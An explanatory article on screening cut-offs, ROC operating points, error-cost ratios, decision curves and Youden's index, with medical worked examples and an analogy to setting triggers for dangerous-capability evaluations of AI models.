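# Screening cut-offs, ROC operating points and error costs as a model for AI capability triggers

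## What is an operating point, and why compare an AI evaluation to a screening test?

A screening test divides people or objects into those that need a closer look and those that do not. Most tests give a graded result, such as a pressure reading or a radiologist's degree of suspicion, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, the level at which a result counts as positive. Each cut-off produces its own mix of cases found and false alarms, and the operating point is the mix produced by the cut-off in use. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which results from testing a new model for dangerous capabilities oblige them to add safeguards.

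### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no test

A yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. It can correctly flag someone who has the condition (a true positive, or hit) or correctly clear someone who does not (a true negative). It can also wrongly flag a healthy person (a false positive, or false alarm) or wrongly clear a sick one (a false negative, or miss). The table shows invented results for 10,000 people.

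| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 400 (true positives) | 1,900 (false positives) | 2,300 |
| Test negative | 100 (false negatives) | 7,600 (true negatives) | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of tested people who have the condition, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The equivalent for a single person is the *prior probability*, the probability that they have the condition before the test result is known. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the test flags: 1,900 of 9,500, or 20%. Medical papers often report *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate and is also 80% here. Because sensitivity is calculated only from the first column and the false-positive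 rate only from the second, neither changes when the test moves to a population with more or fewer sick people, provided that the sick and the healthy are each of the same kind as before.

A person who has just received a positive result wants to know the probability that it is right. This is the *positive predictive value*, 400 of 2,300, or about 17%. The *negative predictive value*, the probability that a negative result is right, is 7,600 of 7,700, or about 99%. Both depend heavily on prevalence. Suppose a clinic uses the same test and cut-off where only 1% of people have the condition. Of 10,000 people, 100 have it, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 9,900, which makes 1,980 false alarms. The positive predictive value drops to 80 of 2,060, or about 4%.

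The share of all its answers that a test gets right can be misleading. The test in the table gets 80% right, but a doctor who ignored it and declared all 10,000 people healthy would be right 95% of the time. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, makes this point about a disease that 5% of patients have, and adds that two tests with the same share of right answers can make very different errors. In his example, each test gets about 87% of 1,200 cases right. Test A finds 140 of the 200 sick patients and raises a false alarm for 100 of the 1,000 healthy ones. Test B finds only 80 of the sick patients but raises only 40 false alarms. Which test a hospital should prefer depends on what happens to patients after a miss and after a false alarm.

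### From overlapping scores to a curve

Errors occur because the scores of sick and healthy people overlap. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains this with a simplified example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high fluid pressure in the eye. In its hypothetical population, every eye with a pressure below 10 is healthy and every eye above 40 has glaucoma, but readings between 10 and 40 occur in both groups. On a graph, the readings form two overlapping humps, with healthy eyes on the left and diseased eyes on the right. A cut-off is a vertical line through both humps. The sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes to the right of the line, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy eyes to the right of it.

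With the cut-off at 10, the test catches nearly every case of glaucoma but also flags a great many healthy people. At 20, it flags 90% of people with glaucoma and 50% of healthy people. At 35, it flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of the cases. Lowering the cut-off flags more people in both groups, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate always rise and fall together.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates for every possible cut-off, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is so strict that nobody tests positive, and ends at the top right, where everybody does. A test no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal between those corners. The better a test separates the two groups, the further its curve bows towards the top left. The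 area under the curve is a common summary, running from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect test. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Each point on the curve corresponds to one cut-off, and the operating point is the point for the cut-off chosen.

In the same year, Swets, Dawes and Monahan applied the idea to mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Suppose each examination produces an estimated probability of cancer. If the clinic follows up every woman at 5% or above, the false-positive rate might be 20% and the sensitivity 80%. If it lowers the cut-off to 2%, the figures might be 50% and 95%. These numbers are illustrative. The lower cut-off finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and flags 30 more of every 100 women without cancer. Because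 women without cancer are far more numerous, the extra false alarms greatly outnumber the extra cancers found. At the 5% prevalence of the table, the lower cut-off would find 75 more cancers among 10,000 women and add 2,850 false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer.

The lower cut-off does not make mammography a better test, and a short calculation can confirm it. One measure of how well a test separates two groups is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations. If both humps are normal curves of equal width, then

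d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The 5% cut-off gives 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The 2% cut-off gives 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. The values are nearly equal, so both pairs of rates fit what is practically a single curve, and the clinic has only moved along it.

The article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of what goes wrong when people overlook this. Two participants take a memory test for faces, and both have a d′ of 2.0. One gets 84% of the answers right and the other 74%, because the second is much more willing to call a face familiar. A researcher who compared the percentages would wrongly conclude that the second person has the worse memory.

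Accuracy, as Swets and colleagues use the word, is therefore a property of the whole curve. Raising it takes better evidence or a better reading of the evidence. The operating point reflects a decision about which errors to tolerate, and a clinic can change it without new equipment. The right point depends on the prevalence and on the *error-cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the correct decision. Decision theory combines the two in a formula.

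A single operating point is not enough to identify the curve it lies on. Metz observes that his tests A and B could lie on the same curve, which would make them equally good tests with different cut-offs, or on different curves, which would make one of them better. Only results at other cut-offs can show which is true.

The method comes from radar and electronics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists used the method to study perception, and Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, describe its later spread to medical decisions and radiology.

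### AI evaluations as screening tests

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The relevant ones here look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some score tasks automatically and others rely on experts to judge the model's work, but the result is usually a matter of degree, such as solving 40% of the tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that the UK government commissioned, recommends such evaluations as one of several layers of risk management, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

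Developers need a rule for acting on a graded result, and many set out their rules in published safety frameworks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* reports that twelve companies published one in 2025 and that outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer judges severe harm possible without further safeguards. A *trigger* is an evaluation result, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to investigate or add safeguards. Some developers also make a *rule-out*, a finding that a model is far enough below a capability threshold to go without the stronger safeguards.

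The threshold is defined by what the model can really do and the trigger by a score, so a model may have crossed the threshold and still score below the trigger, since evaluations are fallible. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that pre-release results do not always predict a model's real-world behaviour.

In the analogy with medicine, the AI model is the person tested and the dangerous capability is the condition. The evaluation is the test, the trigger is the cut-off and the safeguards are the treatment. A miss is a dangerous model that goes into use without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm is a harmless model that its developer delays, restricts or guards at some expense. Since a developer tests its models one at a time, prevalence usually means the prior probability that the model being tested has the capability.

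An AI evaluation can reasonably be compared to a screening test. Swets and colleagues argue that yes-or-no diagnoses share one general process across fields, from detecting tumours to finding explosives in luggage and cracks in aircraft wings. For AI, the comparison is mainly useful for separating two disagreements that are easily confused. Someone who thinks an evaluation hardly distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones is objecting to its ROC curve. Another person may accept the evaluation but think the trigger is too high, which is an objection to the operating point. Lowering the trigger would address that objection, but it wouldn't make the evaluation better at distinguishing the models.

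### The missing labelled positives

All of this assumes we know which of the 10,000 people are ill. Doctors find this out with a *reference standard*, an independent method of determining whether a tested person has the condition. For cancer, it is usually tissue analysis after surgery or autopsy. For people who seem healthy, it is often years of follow-up without symptoms. A *labelled positive* is a case that the reference standard has shown to have the condition.

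To show how such cases produce a curve, Metz simulates a reader who rates 50 positive and 60 negative images on a five-step confidence scale. If only the highest rating counts as a positive decision, sensitivity is 44% and the false-positive rate is 2%. Counting the two highest ratings gives 68% and 5%, the three highest 78% and 18%, and the four highest 90% and 50%. A smooth curve through these four points is the estimated ROC curve.

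All four sensitivities are calculated from the same 50 positives, so their precision depends on that number. Metz gives the standard deviation of a sensitivity *s* measured from *n* positives as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)). For a sensitivity of 78% and 50 positives, this is about 6 percentage points. With 5 positives it would be about 21, and adding negatives would not reduce it. A milder form of this problem has come up in AI research. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) discusses automatic scanners that search the records of AI agents' test runs for violations. A random sample contains enough violations to measure a scanner's sensitivity when they are common, but collecting enough takes much more work when they are rare.

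There are no labelled positives for dangerous capabilities, because no independent method has confirmed that any AI model is dangerous in the sense that a capability threshold describes. A developer's announcement that its own model has crossed a threshold cannot serve as the reference standard if it is based on the evaluation being assessed. Swets and colleagues warn against this in medical imaging, where researchers who use a scan to help decide which patients count as ill end up scoring the scan against itself.

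Developers do have older models that many people have used without any known serious harm. These can serve as *presumed negatives*, cases that one treats as free of the condition without confirmation. If the presumption is right, a developer can use them to estimate a trigger's false-positive rate, which is its horizontal position on the ROC plot. To estimate the trigger's sensitivity, which is its vertical position, the developer also needs positives. It could make a *constructed positive* by training or altering a model so that it has the capability. Until the developer has at least one positive, natural or constructed, it can't calculate the sensitivity, because that would mean dividing zero by zero.

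## How do prevalence and error costs fix the best operating point?

Suppose a clinic has enough labelled positives to draw its ROC curve and must choose a point on it. In the mammography example, lowering the cut-off from 5% to 2% produced 38 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. That change is worth making only if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. The general rule in decision theory comes from applying this comparison to every small change in the cut-off.

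### From expected cost to a slope

Write p for the prevalence, C_miss for the cost of a miss and C_alarm for the cost of a false alarm. Since both costs are relative to the correct decision, a miss costs little if the treatment hardly works. The average cost per person tested is

expected cost = p × C_miss × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × C_alarm × false-positive rate.

The part before the plus sign comes from misses and the part after it from false alarms. Now lower the cut-off slightly, so that sensitivity rises by a small amount Δs and the false-positive rate by a small amount Δf. The clinic saves p × C_miss × Δs on misses and pays an extra (1 − p) × C_alarm × Δf for false alarms. The saving is larger than the extra payment as long as

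Δs/Δf > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_alarm/C_miss].

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at its strict end and flattens towards its lenient end. A clinic that starts with the strictest cut-off should therefore keep lowering it until the slope has fallen to the value on the right-hand side, and then stop. Expected cost is lowest where

slope = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_alarm/C_miss].

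Swets and colleagues credit this result to the 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Their version adds the benefit of a true positive to the cost of a miss, and the benefit of a true negative to the cost of a false alarm, and so measures each error against the correct decision.

The factor (1 − p)/p is the odds against the condition: 9 at a prevalence of 10% and 99 at 1%. A rarer condition makes the best slope steeper and the cut-off stricter. A higher error-cost ratio makes the slope flatter and the cut-off more lenient. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* illustrates the effect of prevalence with a slow-growing cancer. Finding it early adds half a year of life, and a false alarm takes away 0.05 years because surgery is risky for the people being screened, so the error-cost ratio is 10. At a prevalence of 10% the best slope is 0.90, which on the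 example's curve means a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. At 1% the best slope is 9.9, and the figures fall to 42% and 1%, so the best cut-off misses more than half of the cancers even though the test and the harm from each error are unchanged.

### Lines of equal cost and likelihood ratios

The rule can also be applied graphically. Rearranging the expected-cost formula for sensitivity shows that points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line on the ROC plot, with the slope just derived. Lines for lower expected costs are parallel to it and lie higher and further to the left. The best operating point is therefore where a ruler held at that slope above the curve would first touch it when slid down.

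Many tests offer only a few cut-offs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, join the available points with straight segments, and a point is then the best choice whenever the required slope lies between the slopes of the segments on either side of it. Metz's simulated reader, for example, rated images on a five-step scale. Counting the two highest ratings as positive gave a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The segment leading up to that point has a slope of 8, and the segment leading away from it has a slope of 0.77. At a prevalence of 5%, the odds against the condition are 19 to 1, so this cut-off is the best available if a missed case costs between about 2.4 and 25 times as much as a false positive. Because that range is wide, a hospital with such a reader needs only a rough idea of its error costs.

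The slope at a given cut-off is also the *likelihood ratio* for that score, which is how many times more probable the score is in someone who has the condition than in someone who does not. Moving the cut-off down past a score x raises sensitivity in proportion to the height of the positive hump at x, and raises the false-positive rate in proportion to the height of the negative hump there. The slope is therefore the first height divided by the second. In the glaucoma example of Swets and colleagues, the diseased hump is about twice as high as the healthy one at a pressure of 30, so a cut-off of 30 corresponds to a slope of 2. At 20 it is half as high, so the slope is 1/2. They report that cut-offs used in practice mostly fall between a slope of about 5, which is fairly strict, and 1/5, which is fairly lenient.

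### A worked example

Let the scores of people without the condition follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of people with it follow a normal curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The distance d′ is then 2 and the area under the ROC curve is about 0.92. Prevalence is 1%. The likelihood ratio at a score x is

exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

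Setting this equal to the required slope and taking logarithms gives

best cut-off = 1 + ln(slope)/2.

The required slope is 99 divided by the error-cost ratio. The table shows the results for three ratios in a population of 10,000, of whom 100 have the condition.

| Error-cost ratio | Required slope | Best cut-off | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
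| 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 56 | 158 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 16% | 84% | 16 | 1,583 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | −0.16 | 56% | 98% | 2 | 5,565 |

With a ratio of 10, a clinic that follows the rule misses more than half of the cases. With a ratio of 1,000, it flags more than half of the healthy population, and its cut-off lies below the average healthy score. With a ratio of 10,000, it flags about 90% of healthy people and clears only the few with very low scores.

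For the clinic, misjudging the ratio by a factor of 100 in either direction multiplies the cost of errors by nearly eight. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the clinic uses the cut-off for 10, its errors cost about as much as 56,000 false alarms, instead of about 7,100 with the right cut-off. If the true ratio is 10 and the clinic uses the cut-off for 1,000, its errors cost about as much as 5,600 false alarms, instead of 716.

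Equal spreads make the algebra easy, but real scores may not have them. If one normal distribution is wider than the other, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is quadratic in x, and two cut-offs can satisfy the slope condition. Only one of them is a minimum, so the clinic has to compare their expected costs directly.

### The rule for a single case

A doctor with one patient can make the same decision without looking at the curve. Let P be the probability that this patient has the condition, given everything the doctor knows, including the test result. Doing nothing costs P × C_miss on average, and acting costs (1 − P) × C_alarm. Acting is cheaper when

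P > C_alarm/(C_alarm + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the *action probability*, 1/(1 + the error-cost ratio), which is about 9% for a ratio of 10, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive it from the profit of treating someone with the disease and the loss from treating someone without it. They add that the balance between the two is usually subjective and varies by clinician and patient.

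The action probability and the slope formula are two forms of the same rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The patient's probability of disease, P, therefore passes the action probability at the same score where the likelihood ratio passes the required slope. The action probability doesn't include prevalence because P already does. Using the action probability requires only a probability for the individual case, so the rule can be stated even for an AI model whose evaluation has no measured ROC curve.

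People can find it easier to state an action probability than a ratio of costs. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a way to ask for one. Nearly every doctor would biopsy a man with a 99% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, but not one with a 1% risk. The questioner moves the two figures towards each other until the doctor is no longer sure. A doctor who settles on 10% will accept at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer. Nine of the ten are unnecessary, so this doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

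The action probability also depends on how well the treatment works. In another of their examples, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. At a 10% risk of heart attack, the benefit equals the harm, so the action probability is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the action probability would be 5%. A more effective treatment makes a miss more harmful, because the untreated patient loses a larger benefit.

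### When to treat everyone or no one

A test is useful only if its result can change what the doctor does. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats whenever the probability is above 50% will treat the patient either way, so has no reason to order the test.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a *testing threshold*, the disease is so improbable that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a *test-treatment threshold*, it is so probable that the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give both thresholds in closed form. With FPR for the false-positive rate and t for the cost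 of the test itself, including any harm it does, they are

testing threshold = (FPR × C_alarm + t) / (FPR × C_alarm + sensitivity × C_miss)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − FPR) × C_alarm − t) / ((1 − FPR) × C_alarm + (1 − sensitivity) × C_miss).

For the earlier test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, an error-cost ratio of 10 gives thresholds of 2.4% and 29% if the test is free, on either side of the action probability of 9%. The test is worth using when prevalence is between the thresholds, which narrow to 3.7% and 25% if each test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. A clinic where 5% of people have the condition should therefore use the test, but a clinic where 1% have it should not, even if the test is free. Among 10,000 people at the second clinic, the test would produce 20 misses and 1,980 false alarms, for a total cost of 2,180 units, where one unit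 is the cost of a false alarm. Treating no one would miss all 100 cases but cost only 1,000 units. If the ratio were 1,000, testing at the same clinic would cost 21,980 units, and treating all 10,000 people without testing would cost 9,900.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how a test's likelihood ratios turn the single probability threshold for action into two. The ROC plot shows the same split for a free test. The line from the bottom-left corner, where nobody is treated, to the test's operating point has slope 0.80/0.20, or 4. The line from there to the top-right corner, where everybody is treated, has slope 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Treating no one is better than testing if the required slope is above 4, and treating everyone is better if it is below 0.25. Drummond and Holte call the range between these slopes the test's operating range.

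Malaria in young children is a real example of the treat-everyone region. The disease can kill a child under five and the treatment is fairly cheap, so the action probability is low. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, fever alone justifies treatment in countries where malaria is endemic if no test is available. A rapid test is worth its cost only if the clinician would withhold the drug after a negative result.

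A clinic whose test gives graded scores can also move the cut-off before it gives up on testing. In the worked example, the best cut-off has lower error costs than both defaults at all three ratios. With a ratio of 10, errors cost 716 units at the best cut-off and 1,000 if the clinic treats no one. That saves about 0.03 units per person, so no cut-off is worth using if testing one person costs more than 3% of a false alarm. The saving per person is about 0.67 units with a ratio of 100 and 0.28 with a ratio of 1,000. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most when the probability of disease before testing equals the action probability. The two are nearly equal at a ratio of 100, where a doctor without a test would have almost no reason to prefer one default to the other.

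### Net benefit and decision curves

All these calculations need an error-cost ratio, and often nobody will name one. *CAD optimal operating point*, which covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, notes that the costs are hard to quantify, so the software's designers consult radiologists and adjust the reporting threshold for each site. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed calculating how well a test performs at every action probability a reasonable person might hold, then checking whether disagreement over that probability makes any difference.

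Their measure is *net benefit*. For an action probability a,

net benefit = sensitivity × p − false-positive rate × (1 − p) × a/(1 − a).

The factor a/(1 − a) is C_alarm/C_miss, so net benefit is the number of true positives per person tested minus the number of false positives per person tested, with the false positives converted into units of true positives. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Expected cost equals C_miss × (p − net benefit), so the cut-off with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. Rousson and Zumbrunn confirm this by differentiating net benefit, which gives the slope formula again. Böttcher and Felder trace the idea to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts in almost the same way.

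Vickers and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have the aggressive kind. A further yes-or-no test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. The table gives the net benefit per 100 men, calculated from those figures.

| Action probability | Error-cost ratio | Biopsy all men | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy no one |
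|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

At an action probability of 10%, using the test is as good as finding three aggressive cancers per 100 men without any needless biopsies. At 5%, biopsying everyone is better. Using the test is better than biopsying everyone or no one when the action probability is between about 7%, the probability of cancer after a negative result, and 31%, the probability after a positive one.

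A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the action probability, with one line for each policy. The same hypothetical study includes a statistical model that estimates each man's risk, and the model's line is the highest except at action probabilities below 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. Two doctors who regard a missed cancer as 4 times and 30 times as bad as a needless biopsy would therefore both choose the model, although they would biopsy different men. Rousson and Zumbrunn use real data on 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model based on cholesterol alone did better than treating everyone or treating no one for action probabilities between about 15% and 35%. A model with six variables extended the range to about 50%.

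Decision curves can show which test to use if their lines don't cross within the plausible range of costs, but they can't be used to choose the cut-off. Vickers and colleagues point out that if nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision. The method also requires estimated probabilities that are roughly correct. Dividing all of a model's estimates by ten would leave the ROC curve unchanged, because the patients would still be in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might well refuse a biopsy he needed.

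### Capping one error rate

The Neyman-Pearson approach does not require error costs. It sets a maximum for one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) wanted rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, such as rejecting a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times. They compared the choice between errors to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They wrote that mathematics can be used to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

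On the ROC plot, a maximum false-positive rate of 5% is a vertical line, and the operating point is where the line meets the curve. A maximum miss rate of 5% is a horizontal line at a sensitivity of 95%. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule under such a cap is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so capping an error rate and minimising cost both give points from the same set. Swets and colleagues recommend a cap when people can name the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate. A cap also suits a clinic with a fixed number of follow-up appointments, because when the condition is rare, nearly all positive results are false alarms, and limiting them limits the demand for appointments.

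*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that if an analyst caps an error rate at 5% and adjusts the cut-off until the rate in the sample is exactly 5%, the true rate still has a substantial chance of being higher. Its method ranks the scores in the capped class and picks a cut-off strict enough to respect the cap with high probability. In the simplest case, the analyst caps the miss rate and sets the cut-off at the lowest score among n labelled positives. The true miss rate is then above 5% with probability 0.95 to the power n, so the analyst needs at least 59 labelled positives to bring that probability below 5%. A cap on the false-positive rate takes a similar number of negatives and no positives, but without positives the analyst cannot measure the sensitivity that remains.

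A cap on an error rate does not depend on prevalence. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) mentions this as a property of its method, and it is convenient when nobody knows how common the condition is. However, the same cap implies a different ratio of error costs at each prevalence. In the worked example, a maximum false-positive rate of 5% puts the cut-off at 1.64, with a sensitivity of 64% and a slope of 3.6. At a prevalence of 1%, that is the best operating point only if a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% the implied ratio is 2.5, and at 0.1% it is 275. A better test also changes the ratio. If the positive scores averaged 4 instead of 2, the same cap at 1% prevalence would imply a ratio of about 410, although the harm from each error had not changed. Someone who sets a cap can calculate the implied ratio from a rough guess at the prevalence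 and ask whether they would defend it.

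## Why not simply maximise sensitivity plus specificity?

Many medical researchers choose the cut-off with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which lets them avoid specifying an error-cost ratio or a cap on an error rate. This method is not neutral, because it minimises expected cost only for one error-cost ratio, which depends on the prevalence.

### Youden's index

Researchers usually report the sum as *Youden's index*,

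J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a test no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% has an index of 0.60. On the ROC plot, the two rates are equal everywhere on the diagonal, so the index is the height of an operating point above the diagonal. Maximising it means finding the highest such point.

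Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ. Linn and Grunau (2006), in *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, describe one way he arrived at his index. He subtracted the share of people with the disease whom the test gets wrong from the share it gets right, did the same for people without the disease, and averaged the two results. The two groups count equally, however many people each contains.

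Youden's J seems to need neither prevalence nor costs. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes statisticians who recommended it for this reason. The index itself does not change with prevalence, because sensitivity and specificity do not.

Researchers still use the index widely. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, a 2025 methods paper, describes it as one of the oldest and most widely used ways to choose a cut-off. *Machine learning-based predictive model for high-grade cytokine release syndrome*, a 2025 paper on a dangerous immune reaction to a cancer treatment, defines the optimal operating point as the cut-off with the highest index. *Diagnostic performance and inter-observer reproducibility of glomerular PLA2R immunohistochemistry*, a 2026 study of a stain for kidney tissue, calls the same choice "statistically optimal",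 but adds that laboratories should also consider the clinical context and whether different observers agree. These examples don't show what share of diagnostic papers follow the practice.

### The implied cost ratio

Smits proved that maximising the index is the same as minimising expected cost with a particular pair of weights. Let r be the cost of a miss as a share of the two error costs added together:

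r = C_miss/(C_miss + C_alarm).

With p for the prevalence, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the one that maximises

p × r × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × specificity.

Now set r equal to 1 − p. The expression becomes

p × (1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity).

The factor p × (1 − p) is the same at every cut-off, so the best cut-off is the one with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is also the one with the highest index. Anyone who maximises the index is therefore choosing as if r were 1 − p. Smits calls r the cost ratio. In terms of the error-cost ratio C_miss/C_alarm, the implied value is

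(1 − p)/p,

or the odds against the condition. A miss counts as much as 99 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, 19 at 5%, 3 at 25% and one at 50%. At 75%, it counts as much as a third of a false alarm.

The slope formula gives the same answer. Sensitivity plus specificity is greatest where the ROC curve is highest above the diagonal, which is where its slope has fallen to 1. The formula requires a slope of 1 only if the error-cost ratio equals the odds against the condition. The action probability then equals the prevalence, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A doctor using this cut-off treats everyone whose risk is above the group's average.

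Youden wrote, in a passage that Smits quotes, that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". The index gives the two error rates equal weight, but this usually gives individual errors unequal weight. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the disease. One percentage point of sensitivity is then one sick person and one percentage point of specificity is 99 healthy people, so the index treats one miss as equivalent to 99 false alarms.

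Smits illustrates the result with two invented groups of 120 people, with prevalences of 25% and 75%. The test has three possible cut-offs, and its sensitivity and specificity at each are the same in both groups, so the index is highest at cut-off 2 in both. Smits compares the index with a rule that gives a miss and a false alarm equal costs. This rule uses weighted kappa, a rescaled form of expected cost that can favour a different cut-off from expected cost itself. It selects cut-off 3 in the 25% group and cut-off 2 in the 75% group. The index selects the same cut-off in both groups only because its implied costs change with prevalence. A miss counts as much as three false alarms at 25%, and a false alarm counts as much as three misses at 75%.

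Such a change is hard to defend as a statement about harm. In Smits's example, lung cancer is more common in men than in women, but an oncologist would hardly think a missed cancer less serious in a man for that reason.

### Does the index give misses too little weight?

An index that weights sensitivity and specificity equally sometimes gives misses too little weight, but not always, even in medicine, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, discuss a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. In their sample of 894 women, 49% had a malignant tumour, so the index implies an error-cost ratio of about 1. Clinicians from several countries gave action probabilities between 5% and 40%, which correspond to ratios between 19 and 1.5. By every clinician's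 standard, the index gives too little weight to a missed cancer.

For rare conditions, the index can give misses too much weight. The National Academies' example of a slow-growing cancer, described earlier, has an error-cost ratio of 10. At a prevalence of 10%, the index implies a ratio of 9, which is nearly right, but at 1% it implies 99, about ten times too high.

In the worked example with a prevalence of 1%, using the test at the cut-off with the highest index can be worse than ignoring the test. The index is highest at a cut-off of 1, which is almost exactly the best cut-off for a cost ratio of 100. If the true ratio is 10, the error cost at this cut-off is about 1,730 units per 10,000 people, where one unit is the cost of a false alarm. The error cost would be 716 units at the best cut-off and 1,000 if the clinic treated no one. If the true ratio is 1,000, the error cost is about 17,400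 units, compared with about 7,100 at the best cut-off and 9,900 if the clinic treats everyone.

*Preoperative risk score for malignancy in Bethesda III thyroid nodules* (2026) gives enough detail to repeat the comparison with real patients. It scored 85 thyroid lumps with inconclusive biopsy results, of which 20 were malignant, and recommended a cut-off of 10 points because that cut-off had the highest index. A false alarm is an unnecessary operation, and a miss is a cancer left in place. The last three columns give the total cost of errors, in units of one false alarm, for three possible error-cost ratios, with the lowest cost in each column in bold.

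| Cut-off | Cancers missed (of 20) | Benign nodules flagged (of 65) | Youden's index | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 4 | Cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 49 | 0.25 | 49 | 49 | **49** |
| 5 | 1 | 40 | 0.33 | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 34 | 0.38 | 36 | 42 | 54 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 0.53 | 19 | **34** | 64 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 0.48 | 16 | 40 | 88 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.35 | **15** | 51 | 123 |

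Maximising the index amounts to counting a missed cancer as 65/20, or 3.25, times as bad as an unnecessary operation. A cut-off of 10 gives the least total harm of those in the table for any ratio between 2 and 6.5. A surgeon who thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary operation should use a cut-off of 4. For this surgeon, the recommended cut-off is barely better than operating on all 85 patients, which would do harm equal to 65 unnecessary operations.

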